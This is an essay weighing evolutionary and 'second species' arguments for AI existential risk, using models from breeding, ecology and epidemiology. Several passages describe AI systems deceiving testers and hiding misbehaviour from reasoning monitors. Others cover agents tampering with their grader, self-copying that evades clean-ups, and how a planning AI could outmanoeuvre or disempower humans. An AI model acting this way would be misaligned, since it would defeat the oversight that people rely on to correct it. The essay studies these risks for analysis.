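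Many domestic species can return to the wild. *Getting Back to Nature*, a 2019 review of feral animals and plants, describes how domestication often makes organisms less fit for life in nature, yet some escape and thrive. Feral dogs remain much friendlier than wolves because they start with the genes that breeders chose. A feral AI would likewise start with the traits its developers had trained into it. Selection might take many generations to remove those traits, though how many is unknown, and a capable AI could remove them faster by editing itself.

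Boudry and Friederich point out that companies in aviation and nuclear power competed hard while both technologies became much safer, because passengers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They concede that AI is harder to regulate. A reactor has a limited number of known ways to fail, while a general-purpose AI can cause harm in many unrelated ways, and engineers understand its inner workings far less well. These differences could make AI dangerous, but they don't amount to selection for selfishness.

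### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the evolutionary argument in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in PNAS. According to their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, evolvable AI means systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a *breeder scenario*, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from an *ecosystem scenario*, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. The two scenarios closely match domesticated and feral AI.

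Experiments with small programs provide evidence about ecosystems. In Tierra, a digital world from the early 1990s, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites that used other programs' copying instructions soon appeared, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. Nobody had designed either kind, and neither was remotely intelligent. However, all the programs ran inside a simulation that its owner could switch off.

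The three scientists do not claim that AI is already evolving in an ecosystem, but Boudry reports in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that they see techniques such as the Darwin Gödel Machine as "edging closer" to that. He disagrees, and thinks the Darwin Gödel Machine is still a breeding programme, even if an automated one, because people chose the coding tests that determine which of its agents produce offspring.

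HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises another argument by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help organisms escape it. This is how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics and how Australia's rabbits became resistant to the myxoma virus.

Repeated clean-ups can make evasive copies of a self-replicating program the majority within a few rounds. Suppose each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those with a change that helps them evade removal, and that all survivors then multiply equally fast. The ratio of evasive to ordinary copies grows by a factor of 50 each round. If one copy in a million is evasive at the start, evasive copies make up about 11% of the population after three rounds and 86% after four. If no copy is evasive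 at the start and none becomes so, repeated clean-ups shrink the population. Selection for evasion therefore depends on heritable variation, which self-copying does not always provide.

They expect danger before AI reaches human level, because harming or manipulating another organism doesn't take superior intelligence. The rabies virus has no brain, but it changes its host's behaviour in ways that help it spread. A program that copied itself efficiently could also take electricity and computing power that people need. If they are right, developers who watch only for superintelligence might miss the threat. But rabies evolved this ability over a long time in living hosts, so it is better evidence of what evolution can do than of how soon AI might do the same.

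### Copying without evolving

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other machines to do so. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not itself evolve, but think it could lead to an ecosystem.

Hintze (2026) notes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a computer can copy a model's weights exactly, and a population of identical copies has no variation for selection to act on. Hintze tested other forms of reproduction with very small language models, the largest with about 1.2 million weights, in a sandbox without network access. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring were exact copies of their parent, and the rest had fatal copying errors. After Hintze added material that served no function, one harmless error passed to all 20 offspring in the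 next generation, which showed that these models could inherit variation.

Selection improved the small models, adapted them to narrow niches and favoured accurate copying. Organisms never copy themselves perfectly, but a language model could reduce its error rate to zero and so stop evolving. Hintze found that it is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring.

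AI systems with identical weights could still evolve. Rana and Singh count stored prompts, memories and tools as heritable material, and an AI agent can change all of these without changing its weights. Two copies with the same weights might then behave differently and spread at different rates. A feral population could begin as exact copies and acquire variation later.

### Who does the selecting

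Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that Boudry and Friederich assume a central authority over AI reproduction. To them, AI reproduction looks more like ecology than farming, because anyone can copy and modify an AI whose developer has published its weights, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread.

Boudry answers that farming was never centralised either, since thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without a common plan. He thinks many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AIs will become selfish in the same way. That is plausible for AI as a whole, but less reassuring if one feral type would be enough to cause a disaster, because more breeders also mean more chances that one will release it.

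The three also argue that later selection can undo a developer's work. A company may choose an obedient model, but social media platforms may then favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attack. Boudry accepts that this could do harm but compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes. In both cases, people want the harmful product because it is profitable. Whether people are doing the selecting matters for policy, because governments can regulate or prosecute human breeders but would have to hunt down a feral program directly.

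Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also hold that existing models already deceive, which makes it harder for people to select the safe ones. Boudry replies that language models learn from human writing, so they produce deceptive text when a scenario calls for it, much as they would write love letters in a romance. Companies also retrain models that behave this way. In a shorter version of his case, which PNAS published in July 2026, he argued that AI was not yet a Darwinian threat. Müller and colleagues answered that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the deception came from evolution or from training.

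Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that a moth's false eyespots benefit the genes that produce them, while a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future spread does not depend on deception. Heylighen (2026) similarly argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models lack the drives for self-maintenance that selection gave organisms, which must constantly maintain themselves or die. The models take their goals from users' prompts instead.

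Boudry's reply is strongest for a model already in use. Before release, testers may send a model back for retraining if it visibly misbehaves, but pass one that hides the same behaviour. Whether a model's weights spread then depends partly on whether it deceives the testers, and this is the feedback Boudry says is missing. Heylighen's point has a similar limit, because the programs in Tierra started without drives and still evolved into parasites.

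In their original paper, Boudry and Friederich had raised the problem of testers being fooled. They thought the argument risked being circular, because an AI that hides selfish motives must already have them. They added that a Darwinian explanation would require AIs to become gradually more selfish over many generations without developers noticing. An AI that acquired such motives in one training run could still be dangerous, but evolution would not be the cause.

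Another weakness of testing, according to Müller and colleagues, is that it may miss rare catastrophic failures. They call the evaluation of complex AI "phenotypic" because testers judge behaviour without understanding what produces it. Ten thousand tests would miss a one-in-a-million fault 99% of the time, but the fault would occur about a hundred times in a hundred million tasks. Boudry replies that dog breeders also worked without this understanding for millennia. Such breeding sometimes went wrong, however, and Boudry and Friederich themselves note that some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. Growers can stop planting a poisonous potato, but people can withdraw a faulty AI as easily only while they control its copies.

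The original paper by Müller and colleagues also asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant that people already knew before the pandemic how such diseases emerge and could have regulated those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. On either reading, the comparison supports precaution more than the claim that AI has begun to evolve.

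Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about precaution. They want regulation to start from the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry thinks this rule leaves out the harm of refusing a technology, and cites the years of opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified rice. He still supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. He expects some AI to go feral eventually, but thinks defenders would probably contain it, as they have contained computer viruses.

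### Does selecting for ability erode control?

The central disagreement is over whether selecting AI for ability makes it harder to control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that farmers could safely select for milk or fur colour because neither trait helps an animal escape. AI developers select for intelligence, the trait that keeps people in charge of animals. Boudry answers that programmers have improved chess computers for decades, until they far surpassed the best human players, without making them any harder to control.

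Animal breeders have a formula for this kind of side effect. If they select for a trait *x*, another trait *y* changes in each generation by

*i* × *h*(*x*) × *h*(*y*) × *r*(*g*)

measured in standard deviations of *y*. The intensity *i* describes how strict the selection is, and equals 1 when breeders keep roughly the top 38% of animals. Each *h* is the square root of the trait's heritability, the share of its variation that comes from inherited differences that parents pass on. The genetic correlation *r*(*g*) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the same genes affect both traits. (It has nothing to do with the returns to software research, *r*.)

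Let *x* be an AI's ability and *y* its controllability. If *i* = 1, *h* = 0.7 for both traits and the genetic correlation is −0.3, controllability changes by 1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × (−0.3), or about −0.15 standard deviations, each generation, while ability rises by 0.49. After ten generations at that rate, the average AI would be less controllable than about 93% of the original population. These numbers are illustrative, and the two sides dispute the correlation. Breeding for ability would leave controllability unchanged if the correlation were zero, and would increase it if the correlation were +0.3.

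Chess computers suggest a correlation near zero, but they are weak evidence about general-purpose AI. A chess program cannot write code, deceive a tester or open a network connection, so greater skill gives it no new way to escape. Boudry also cites a commentator's finding that newer language models score better on tests of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. That would fit a positive correlation, but developers have also worked harder on alignment, so the scores reflect both a side effect of greater ability and direct selection for alignment.

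Dairy farming is a more useful precedent. For decades, breeders selected Holstein cows mainly for milk, and the cows' fertility declined because the two traits have a negative genetic correlation. Breeders in several countries then added fertility to their selection criteria, and the decline slowed or reversed. A negative correlation makes it harder to select for both traits, but it does not make a decline in one of them inevitable.

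In the AI example, holding controllability steady would slow progress only modestly. Developers would have to select for controllability directly with an intensity of about 0.3, since 0.3 × 0.7² cancels the fall of 0.147. The correlation works in both directions, so Müller and colleagues' trade-off between utility and controllability would reduce the gain in ability from 0.49 to about 0.45, or by about 9%. But a company racing its rivals might not accept even that loss, and testers can measure controllability far less reliably than farmers can count calves.

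The formula also assumes that many genes with small effects vary in a breeding population. An AI company can change its training method between models, which might remove a harmful correlation or create one. The formula would not apply at all to a confined AI that redesigned itself.

### Evaluators who can be fooled

Harris's model shows what could happen if people reward apparent ability. Suppose an AI's fitness is its real usefulness plus whatever it gains by deceiving the people who judge it. An honest AI with a usefulness of 8 is less fit than one with a usefulness of 7 that gains 3 by deception. Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing identical descendants. When deception adds to fitness, selection therefore favours AIs that are both capable and deceptive.

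In this model, selection favors AIs that design AIs that are themselves good at designing AIs, because immediate success is not enough. A line that triples at once and then stays the same size will eventually be outnumbered by one that starts slowly but doubles every generation.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on performance in well-defined computing tasks instead of on human judgement. AI systems could then no longer succeed by charming a human judge, but they could still cheat if the test were not secure. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites the OpenAI evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in, in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them.

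Lo and Zhao ask when selection would favour AIs that help people. In their model, an *aligned* copy uses some of its resources to help people, while a *self-directed* copy uses all of them to reproduce. Selection could favour aligned copies because copies of the same AI use the same infrastructure and can all fail together, and people may then restore the ones that helped them. Without that possibility, helping looks like a losing strategy, especially as competitors also benefit from a thriving human population.

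Suppose self-directed copies double in an ordinary generation and aligned copies grow by half. Every tenth generation, a failure destroys every self-directed copy, but people restore the aligned ones. A line of only self-directed copies grows 512-fold in nine generations and then disappears. A line in which one copy in five is aligned grows by a factor of 1.9 in each ordinary generation and keeps a fifth of its size after the failure, so it ends about 65 times its original size.

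This advantage depends on people identifying which AIs helped them, and on the AIs being unable to restore themselves. If people judge too poorly or the AIs become too independent, selection favours no alignment at all. People may also stop judging carefully, because judging takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. A lone AI in a box has no competing lines, so selection would make it neither helpful nor selfish.

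In the model, weak penalties don't discourage self-directed behaviour, while very strong ones can make looking aligned or evading control more advantageous than complying. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and strong pressure led the models to hide it instead of stopping. Forced alignment also fades once the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding it.

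Selection may favour some alignment but not enough for people to survive. If AIs can restore themselves, they gain less from humans as the human population shrinks, so alignment falls further and the model can end in human extinction. If AIs cannot restore themselves, a decline in the human population also weakens them, and under Lo and Zhao's assumptions they never drive humans extinct.

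## Whether a more intelligent species drives others to extinction

AI might also displace humans without selection among many AIs. The second species argument requires only one AI that is more intelligent than people.

### The premises of the second species argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki page by AI Impacts, argues that humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. It adds that if another "species" with better abilities appears, humans will lose control of the future, which will then lose most of its value, and that AI will be such a species.

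The middle step combines two claims. Losing control would ruin the future only if whatever took control wanted things that people don't value, so the argument also needs a premise about goals. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, supplies one. He thinks that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of all of the following:

- People build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
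- Those AIs are autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- Their goals conflict with what people want.
- They gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo is most confident that people will build such AIs and least confident that the AIs will pursue large-scale goals. He expects training to reward goal-directed behaviour, and some of the resulting goals to grow in scope. But he admits he may be picturing AI as too human. Humans succeeded through both intelligence and a relentless drive to survive and thrive. If an AI had the intelligence without the drive, the rise of humans would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

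In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues for existential risk from AI in a way that does not depend on the comparison with species. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking. These systems also make plans and understand what they would gain from power over people. His six premises are that (1) such systems become feasible by 2070, (2) people have strong incentives to build them, (3) safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use, (4) some of those in use seek power in harmful ways, (5) this permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and (6) this outcome is an existential catastrophe.

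None of these premises involves chimpanzees, an intelligence explosion or a single dominant AI, so the argument could succeed even if the analogy failed. Carlsmith uses the analogy only as motivation. In a 2024 essay, he reduces it to the claims that advanced AIs would be like a second, more powerful species and that this is scary. He calls it "very far from airtight logic".

His main reservation is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces an AI, though they may not control it well enough. Human control over a boxed AI that redesigns itself would shrink as the AI took over more of its own design.

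### Intelligence and dominance among animals

Among species other than humans, intelligence is not obviously correlated with dominance. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not seem to dominate them. Carlsmith makes the same point about chimpanzees, which have never controlled the fate of mice.

A defender of the argument can answer that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold, which humans alone have crossed. That fits the facts, but one example isn't enough to tell whether a species twice as intelligent as humans would gain a little more power or overwhelming power. Nor is it enough to tell which abilities matter. Superior arithmetic alone doesn't bring dominance, for example, since calculators outperform humans at it without dominating them.

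The meeting of Neanderthals and modern humans is the closest precedent for contact between two intelligent species. Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of modern humans, and they disappeared around 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. Researchers still disagree about whether competition, disease, climate or small populations caused their extinction. The two groups also interbred, and most people outside Africa carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA. The extinction is compatible with the second species argument, but no one has established that a difference in intelligence caused it.

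*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) goes further and questions whether general intelligence helps even the species that has it. No intelligent species has yet shown that it can prevent its own extinction, and intelligence has created new dangers, including nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. The paper concedes that only an intelligent species could deliberately prevent a mass extinction. But a species that is bad at surviving can still be very dangerous to others while it exists, so the paper's doubts do little to weaken the second species argument.

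### Brains or culture

Many researchers think human power comes more from culture than from individual brains. In *What Makes Us Smart*, Henrich (2023) attributes human brilliance to people sharing information over generations, and argues that larger and better connected groups innovate faster. A person who had learned nothing from others would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

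Other animals have little culture that accumulates, even though culture is so useful. Stout and Hecht (2017) discuss one proposed explanation, that the mechanisms for learning from others are hard to evolve. A species that takes even a small step towards them might then enter a loop in which culture favours better brains, which in turn support more culture.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, uses the role of culture to reject the ape comparison altogether. Humans went from no symbolic language to an advanced one, and from no accumulating technology to a great deal of it. He calls these zero-to-one steps, which nobody can take again. For example, an AI could improve on human physics but could not repeat the step from no physics to some. People also understand computation, economics and game theory well enough to reason about minds more capable than their own, which chimpanzees cannot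 do.

Understanding an opponent in general terms is not much protection, however. A grandmaster may know exactly how a chess program works and still lose to it. Vinding puts the best human chess rating at 2882 and perfect play at about 3600, and notes that this gap is far smaller than the one between a beginner and the best human. But the best human would still score less than 2% of the available points against a perfect player. Humans might be near the ceiling in many fields and still lose nearly every contest against a superior opponent.

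If culture explains human power, a lone AI in a box might be as limited as a lone human, which would fit Hanson's view that innovation comes from large communities. But a modern AI starts with much of what people have written, and a box with enough chips could run thousands of copies that share discoveries. Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among many AIs to matter on the way to superintelligence. The copies in the box would form a small, fast culture, but without access to the laboratories and factories where humans test their ideas.

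### Apes and humans as a precedent for a sudden jump

Yudkowsky and others also use the evolution of humans from apes as evidence that AI could improve suddenly. As *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises the evidence, ancestors apparently no more capable than chimpanzees evolved in a geologically short time into a species with language, art and science. Because human and chimpanzee brains are still very similar, some theorists infer that intelligence has what *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* calls a "secret sauce". An AI that acquired it might advance just as abruptly.

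Christiano, who expects gradual progress, replies with what *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls the changing selection pressures argument. Evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture, because these did little to help a chimpanzee succeed. It could therefore have missed simple changes that would have made them much better at all three. Once culture became useful, evolution began selecting for it, and progress looked sudden. AI developers have been selecting for useful abilities all along, so they should already have found most of the simple changes.

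The reply assumes that developers select for the abilities that matter. If their tests don't reward the key ability, developers are no more selecting for it than evolution was in chimpanzees. Byrnes's brain-like AI, which would look unimpressive until late in its development, is an example. For an intelligence explosion, though, the ability that matters most is AI research, and by 2026 the leading companies were measuring and training for it directly. That favours Christiano's side, at least for language models.

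The timing of the human jump is also hard to forecast from. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, or roughly 12,000 generations, and modern science is about 400 years old. Vinding argues that most of the rise in human power came between early humans and today's, whose brains differ little. A believer in the "secret sauce" can accept this and add that machines would build on a new ability far faster than people did. That may be true, but fossils cannot confirm it because it is a claim about machines.

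### Three routes to extinction

Even if a more intelligent AI dominated humans, it wouldn't necessarily destroy them. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 article in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, identifies three ways one species drives another to extinction: competition for resources, hunting and over-consumption, and changes to the climate or to a species' niche.

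They also argue that superior intelligence is not the key factor. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have contributed to a mass extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. A species therefore need not be intelligent to drive others to extinction, although intelligence might still make it more dangerous. Richards and colleagues add that they know of no species, apart from humans, that exterminated a less intelligent one. Cats may be a counterexample. In the 1890s, cats that people had brought to Stephens Island in New Zealand helped to wipe out a small flightless wren. But they were good hunters and the wren had evolved without such predators, so their intelligence may have had little to do with it.

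Richards and colleagues find that AI can't currently use any of the three routes on its own. It doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and data centres. It can't physically hunt people, and it could kill on a large scale only if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, and governments can refuse to give it that control. Its effect on the climate was tiny in 2023 and depends on what people decide to build. A superintelligence would presumably notice that it needed humans, much as humans need the plants that produce oxygen, and try to preserve them.

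They concede that this would change if machines took over mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, cable laying and all the logistics. A superintelligent AI might then regard people as unnecessary. They expect full automation to take a long time because robotics advances more slowly than software, and they think people could intervene at each major step towards it.

A checkpoint helps only if somebody is willing to stop there, and companies have a reason to continue because each step towards automation saves some of them money. An AI's dependence on humans would also not protect everyone, since an AI that needed miners and engineers would not need all eight billion people. If it could plan, it might cooperate only until it no longer needed anyone.

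An AI might persuade people to build what it lacks. Richards and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation, as companies train staff to spot phishing emails, though phishing still works after decades of such training.

For a confined AI, their argument is more convincing as a reason to expect delay. An intelligence explosion in software might take weeks, but mines and chip factories take years to build. During those years, the AI could survive only by keeping its human suppliers alive, and people who had noticed the danger might still be able to act.

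### When one competitor displaces another

Ecologists have a simple model of the first route, competition. It extends the logistic equation to two species:

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂(1 − (*N*₂ + *aN*₁)/*K*₂)

As before, *N* is a species' population, *K* is its population ceiling when it lives alone, and *r* is its growth rate. The per-head effect *a* is how much one individual of species 1 slows the growth of species 2, relative to one more individual of species 2. A matching equation describes species 1, with ceiling *K*₁ and a per-head effect *b* of species 2 on species 1.

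Suppose species 1 has reached its ceiling and only a few members of species 2 remain. The bracket is then close to 1 − *aK*₁/*K*₂, so species 2 keeps shrinking if

*aK*₁ > *K*₂

If *a* = 0.9, *K*₁ = 100 and *K*₂ = 80, then *a* × *K*₁ is 90, which is more than 80, and species 2 dies out. Species 1 must also be able to reach its ceiling. If it starts with a few members among 80 established rivals, it can do so only when *b* × 80 is less than 100.

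With weaker effects, the two species coexist. If *a* and *b* are both 0.7, the populations settle at about 86 and 20, which leaves species 2 at a quarter of the numbers it would have alone.

Intelligence does not appear in the equations, but it could matter by raising *a* or the population ceiling, *K*₁. The ceiling may be the bigger worry with AI. If each copy of an AI had only a hundredth of a person's effect on other people's resources, it would take more than 8,000 copies to displace a human population with a ceiling of 80. But an AI that could build its own power stations and chip factories would keep raising its ceiling, as humans have done with farming and industry.

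The model also makes precise the claim that an AI's dependence on people protects them. Suppose each person can support ten copies of an AI, so that *K*₁ = 10*N*₂. If *a* = 0.01 and the AI reaches that limit, the human population settles at about 73 instead of 80. It can't fall to zero, because the AI's limit would fall with it and people would recover. Full automation removes this protection by making *K*₁ independent of *N*₂.

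Even before then, the protection works only if the AI population declines promptly when the human population does. The reindeer of St Matthew Island depended entirely on lichen but ate most of it anyway, and their population collapsed. A superintelligence would presumably foresee such a collapse, but a simple self-copying program would not.

### Why epidemics spare some hosts

Boudry argues that even an AI that copied itself in the wild would be unlikely to exterminate people, since parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. Many diseases don't wipe out their hosts because, as an epidemic grows, more of the people a patient meets are already immune or dead, so the disease runs out of new hosts before it reaches everyone.

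Suppose that everyone is susceptible at first, people mix at random and nobody can catch the disease twice. Over the whole epidemic, the average person is exposed *R*(1 − *s*) times, where *s* is the share of people who never catch the disease. The chance of having no exposures at all is then

*s* = e^(−*R*(1 − *s*))

If *R* is 3, *s* is about 0.06, so even an unchecked epidemic misses about 6% of people.

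| *R* | Share never infected | Out of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 42% | 3.3 billion |
| 3 | 6% | 480 million |
| 5 | 0.7% | 56 million |
| 10 | 0.005% | 360,000 |

Some infected people would survive too. A disease with an *R* of 3 that killed 90% of those it infected would leave about 15% of the population alive. People also mix less evenly in reality than in the model, so remote communities would have a better than average chance of survival.

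A pathogen that kills quickly usually spreads less. If patients die after three infectious days instead of six, *R* falls from 3 to 1.5, and the share of the population that escapes infection rises from 6% to 42%. In Australia, milder strains of the myxoma virus replaced the deadliest one because rabbits carrying them lived longer and infected more rabbits.

The calculation fails if the pathogen can also live in another species. A species that carries a disease without dying of it, called a reservoir, can keep infecting a rarer species until none are left. If a reservoir gives each remaining animal a 20% chance of infection every year, only about 1% will have avoided infection after 20 years.

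### Fungi, islands and mammoths

Chytrid fungus, which attacks the skin of amphibians, is the clearest exception to Boudry's rule. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in *Science* that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which were presumed extinct. Other scientists later questioned the evidence for many of the species, and Scheele's team defended its estimate. The fungus can drive a rare frog species to extinction because hardier amphibians carry it and its spores survive in water. It probably came from East Asia, where amphibians tolerate it, and the trade in live animals helped spread it.

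Predators can exterminate their prey in much the same way. The brown tree snake reached Guam in the 1940s, probably in military cargo, and eliminated most of the island's native forest birds. As birds became scarce, the snakes survived by eating lizards. On Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, two native species of rat died out within about a decade of black rats arriving in 1899. DNA from museum specimens suggests that the black rats introduced a blood parasite.

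According to IPBES, invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the only cause of 16%. About 90% of the extinctions caused mainly by invaders were on islands, where many species have small populations and nowhere to retreat. Humans are numerous and live on every continent, so an ordinary invader would pose less danger to people than these losses suggest.

Boudry makes an exception for humans, who helped drive many large animals extinct in the late Pleistocene. Around two-thirds of the genera of large mammals disappeared between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, including mammoths and giant ground sloths. Scientists still argue over how much of this was due to a changing climate. Hunters would not have needed to kill many animals. If a population of 10,000 can grow by 4% a year and hunters take 6%, it shrinks by 2% a year and is gone in less than five centuries. As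 on Guam, the hunters could live on other food while the rarest prey disappeared.

Boudry thinks the megafauna are a poor precedent for AI because they faced a uniquely intelligent species with advanced tools, while a feral AI would have to compete with benign, domesticated AIs. But in the second species argument, AI is also a uniquely intelligent rival with better tools. The domesticated AIs would help only if they were roughly as capable as the feral one, and in the basement scenario one AI has become much more capable than all the others.

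Boudry's rule works best for species that have lived together for a long time. A parasite that wiped out its only host would have vanished with it, so the pairs biologists observe today are mostly stable. Chytrid fungus, the tree snake and the first human hunters were all new to the species they destroyed, just as a superintelligent AI would be new to humans.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, are the biological hazard that most resembles AI in this respect. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism built entirely from the opposite forms. No animal or plant has encountered one, so none has had the chance to evolve a defence. Manheim objected to comparing AI with pathogens on the grounds that bodies have evolved defences and institutions do not.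 Mirror bacteria would remove much of that difference.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade many immune defences in people, animals and plants, as well as the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They thought the bacteria could cause lethal infections in many species at once and might be impossible to remove from the environment. In the epidemic model, the whole environment could become a reservoir.

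Some of the 38 had worked towards making mirror cells. The 38 recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support the work, unless compelling evidence emerges that it would be safe. They estimated that nobody would be able to make one for at least a decade.

In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee made a non-binding recommendation for a precautionary global moratorium. Researchers at meetings in Paris and Manchester that year discussed which research to restrict, since individual mirror molecules may make useful medicines and pose no such danger. Scientists still disagree about the risk. No one has a mirror bacterium to test, and doubters question whether one could find enough food outside a laboratory. As with an intelligence explosion, the case for caution rests on argument and indirect evidence.

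Preventing the creation of mirror bacteria is politically easier than preventing dangerous AI, because few people have a commercial reason to want a complete mirror bacterium and scientists can pursue most of the medical benefits without one. Companies expect to earn a great deal from more capable AI, and there is no obvious line between useful and dangerous research. A mirror bacterium would also have no purpose, so it would harm people only where it happened to reach them and could not respond to what they did next.

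### What planning adds

Carlsmith regards other hazards' lack of purpose as the main difference between them and AI. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer to AI because selection or a programmer has shaped them to copy themselves, but they don't plan. An AI that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith argues that an AI that didn't seek power could do only as much harm as its existing power allowed, and that people would have a good chance of noticing and correcting the problem.

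Planning would change each of the three routes to extinction. An AI competing with people for resources could choose when to stop depending on them and avoid conflict until then. An AI that killed people directly could keep searching for survivors even when too few remained to sustain an epidemic. An AI could also alter the environment deliberately, or combine methods so that one worked where another failed.

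An AI's reasons to kill people would weaken as fewer remained. If it sought power only as a means to another goal, it would gain little from hunting down a few scattered survivors who could no longer interfere. It might still kill them to prevent them from one day building a rival AI, or incidentally, by using up the land they lived on. Whether or not the survivors died, humanity would already have lost its long-term prospects.

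Intelligence and determination don't guarantee that one species can exterminate another. People have tried for centuries to get rid of rats, which survive because they breed quickly and hide well. Humans are more vulnerable in some ways, because they breed slowly, as mammoths did, and need farms and supply chains that are easy to find. But humans can recognise an attack and organise against it, which mammoths could not.

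The ability to plan can also make an agent more restrained. A virus can't decide to spare its host so that it can infect more people later, although natural selection sometimes makes viruses less deadly. An AI could foresee what it would lose in a war with humanity, offer a deal, and keep to it for as long as it benefited from doing so.

### Outcomes short of extinction

Most pairs of species never come close to exterminating each other. Some help each other, a relationship called mutualism. In the Ethiopian highlands, gelada monkeys let wolves wander through their herds, even near young geladas that a wolf could easily kill. The wolves mostly leave the geladas alone and hunt rodents, which they catch more often among the herds than elsewhere. Some animals avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish usually do. Many more are indifferent to each other, as most people are to plankton.

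Optimists expect the same mixture of outcomes between humans and a powerful AI, even one whose goals differ from theirs. They argue that greater ability makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as extermination, so they see no reason for extermination to become more common. An AI might trade with people for skills it lacked, or find new sources of energy instead of fighting over existing ones.

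Whether a more intelligent species drives others to extinction depends on which pairs of species are the right comparison. People and plankton coexist partly because they rarely want the same things. A better comparison would be animals that live where a much more powerful species wants to build or farm, and these have fared worse. As humans became more capable, they took over more of the planet, and farming now uses nearly half of all habitable land. When people cleared forests for fields, they destroyed the homes of species they were indifferent to.

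Humans' greater ability has also changed which animals prosper. Livestock made up about 60% of the total mass of mammals, humans 36% and wild mammals 4%, according to a 2018 estimate. The most numerous large mammals today are mostly those people find useful.

Carlsmith regrets that the second species argument presents a new kind of mind only as a threat. He describes a filmmaker who befriended an octopus by approaching it gently, day after day, and Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and said he loved them, until a bear killed him and his girlfriend in 2003. The octopus was safe because the filmmaker was stronger and kind, but Treadwell was weaker than the bears, and his kindness did not protect him.

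A superintelligence might keep people as useful partners, as beekeepers keep bees, or as pets. People might be healthier and safer than they are now, and some optimists point out that a house cat doesn't have to search for food. But a cat's owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds, and an AI that permanently made such decisions for humanity would still have caused an existential catastrophe.

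## How likely each catastrophe is thought to be

Humanity has never gone extinct or lost control of its future, so nobody can estimate the probability of either by counting past cases. For natural hazards, researchers work out which levels of risk are compatible with humanity's long survival. For AI and engineered pathogens, they mostly ask well-informed people to estimate the probability. Both methods produce percentages, but the first rests on much more evidence.

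### The survival record

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, treat extinction from natural causes as an event with a constant yearly rate, *μ*. A species then survives for *T* years with probability

*P* = e^(−*μT*)

Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual extinction rate were 1 in 10,000, their chance of lasting that long would be e^(−20), or about one in 500 million. The chance would be 10% at a rate of 1 in 87,000 and 82% at a rate of one in a million. High rates are therefore hard to reconcile with humanity's survival.

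The limit gets stricter if the record starts earlier, provided that earlier humans faced similar natural dangers.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly rate that gives a 10% chance of survival | Yearly rate that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
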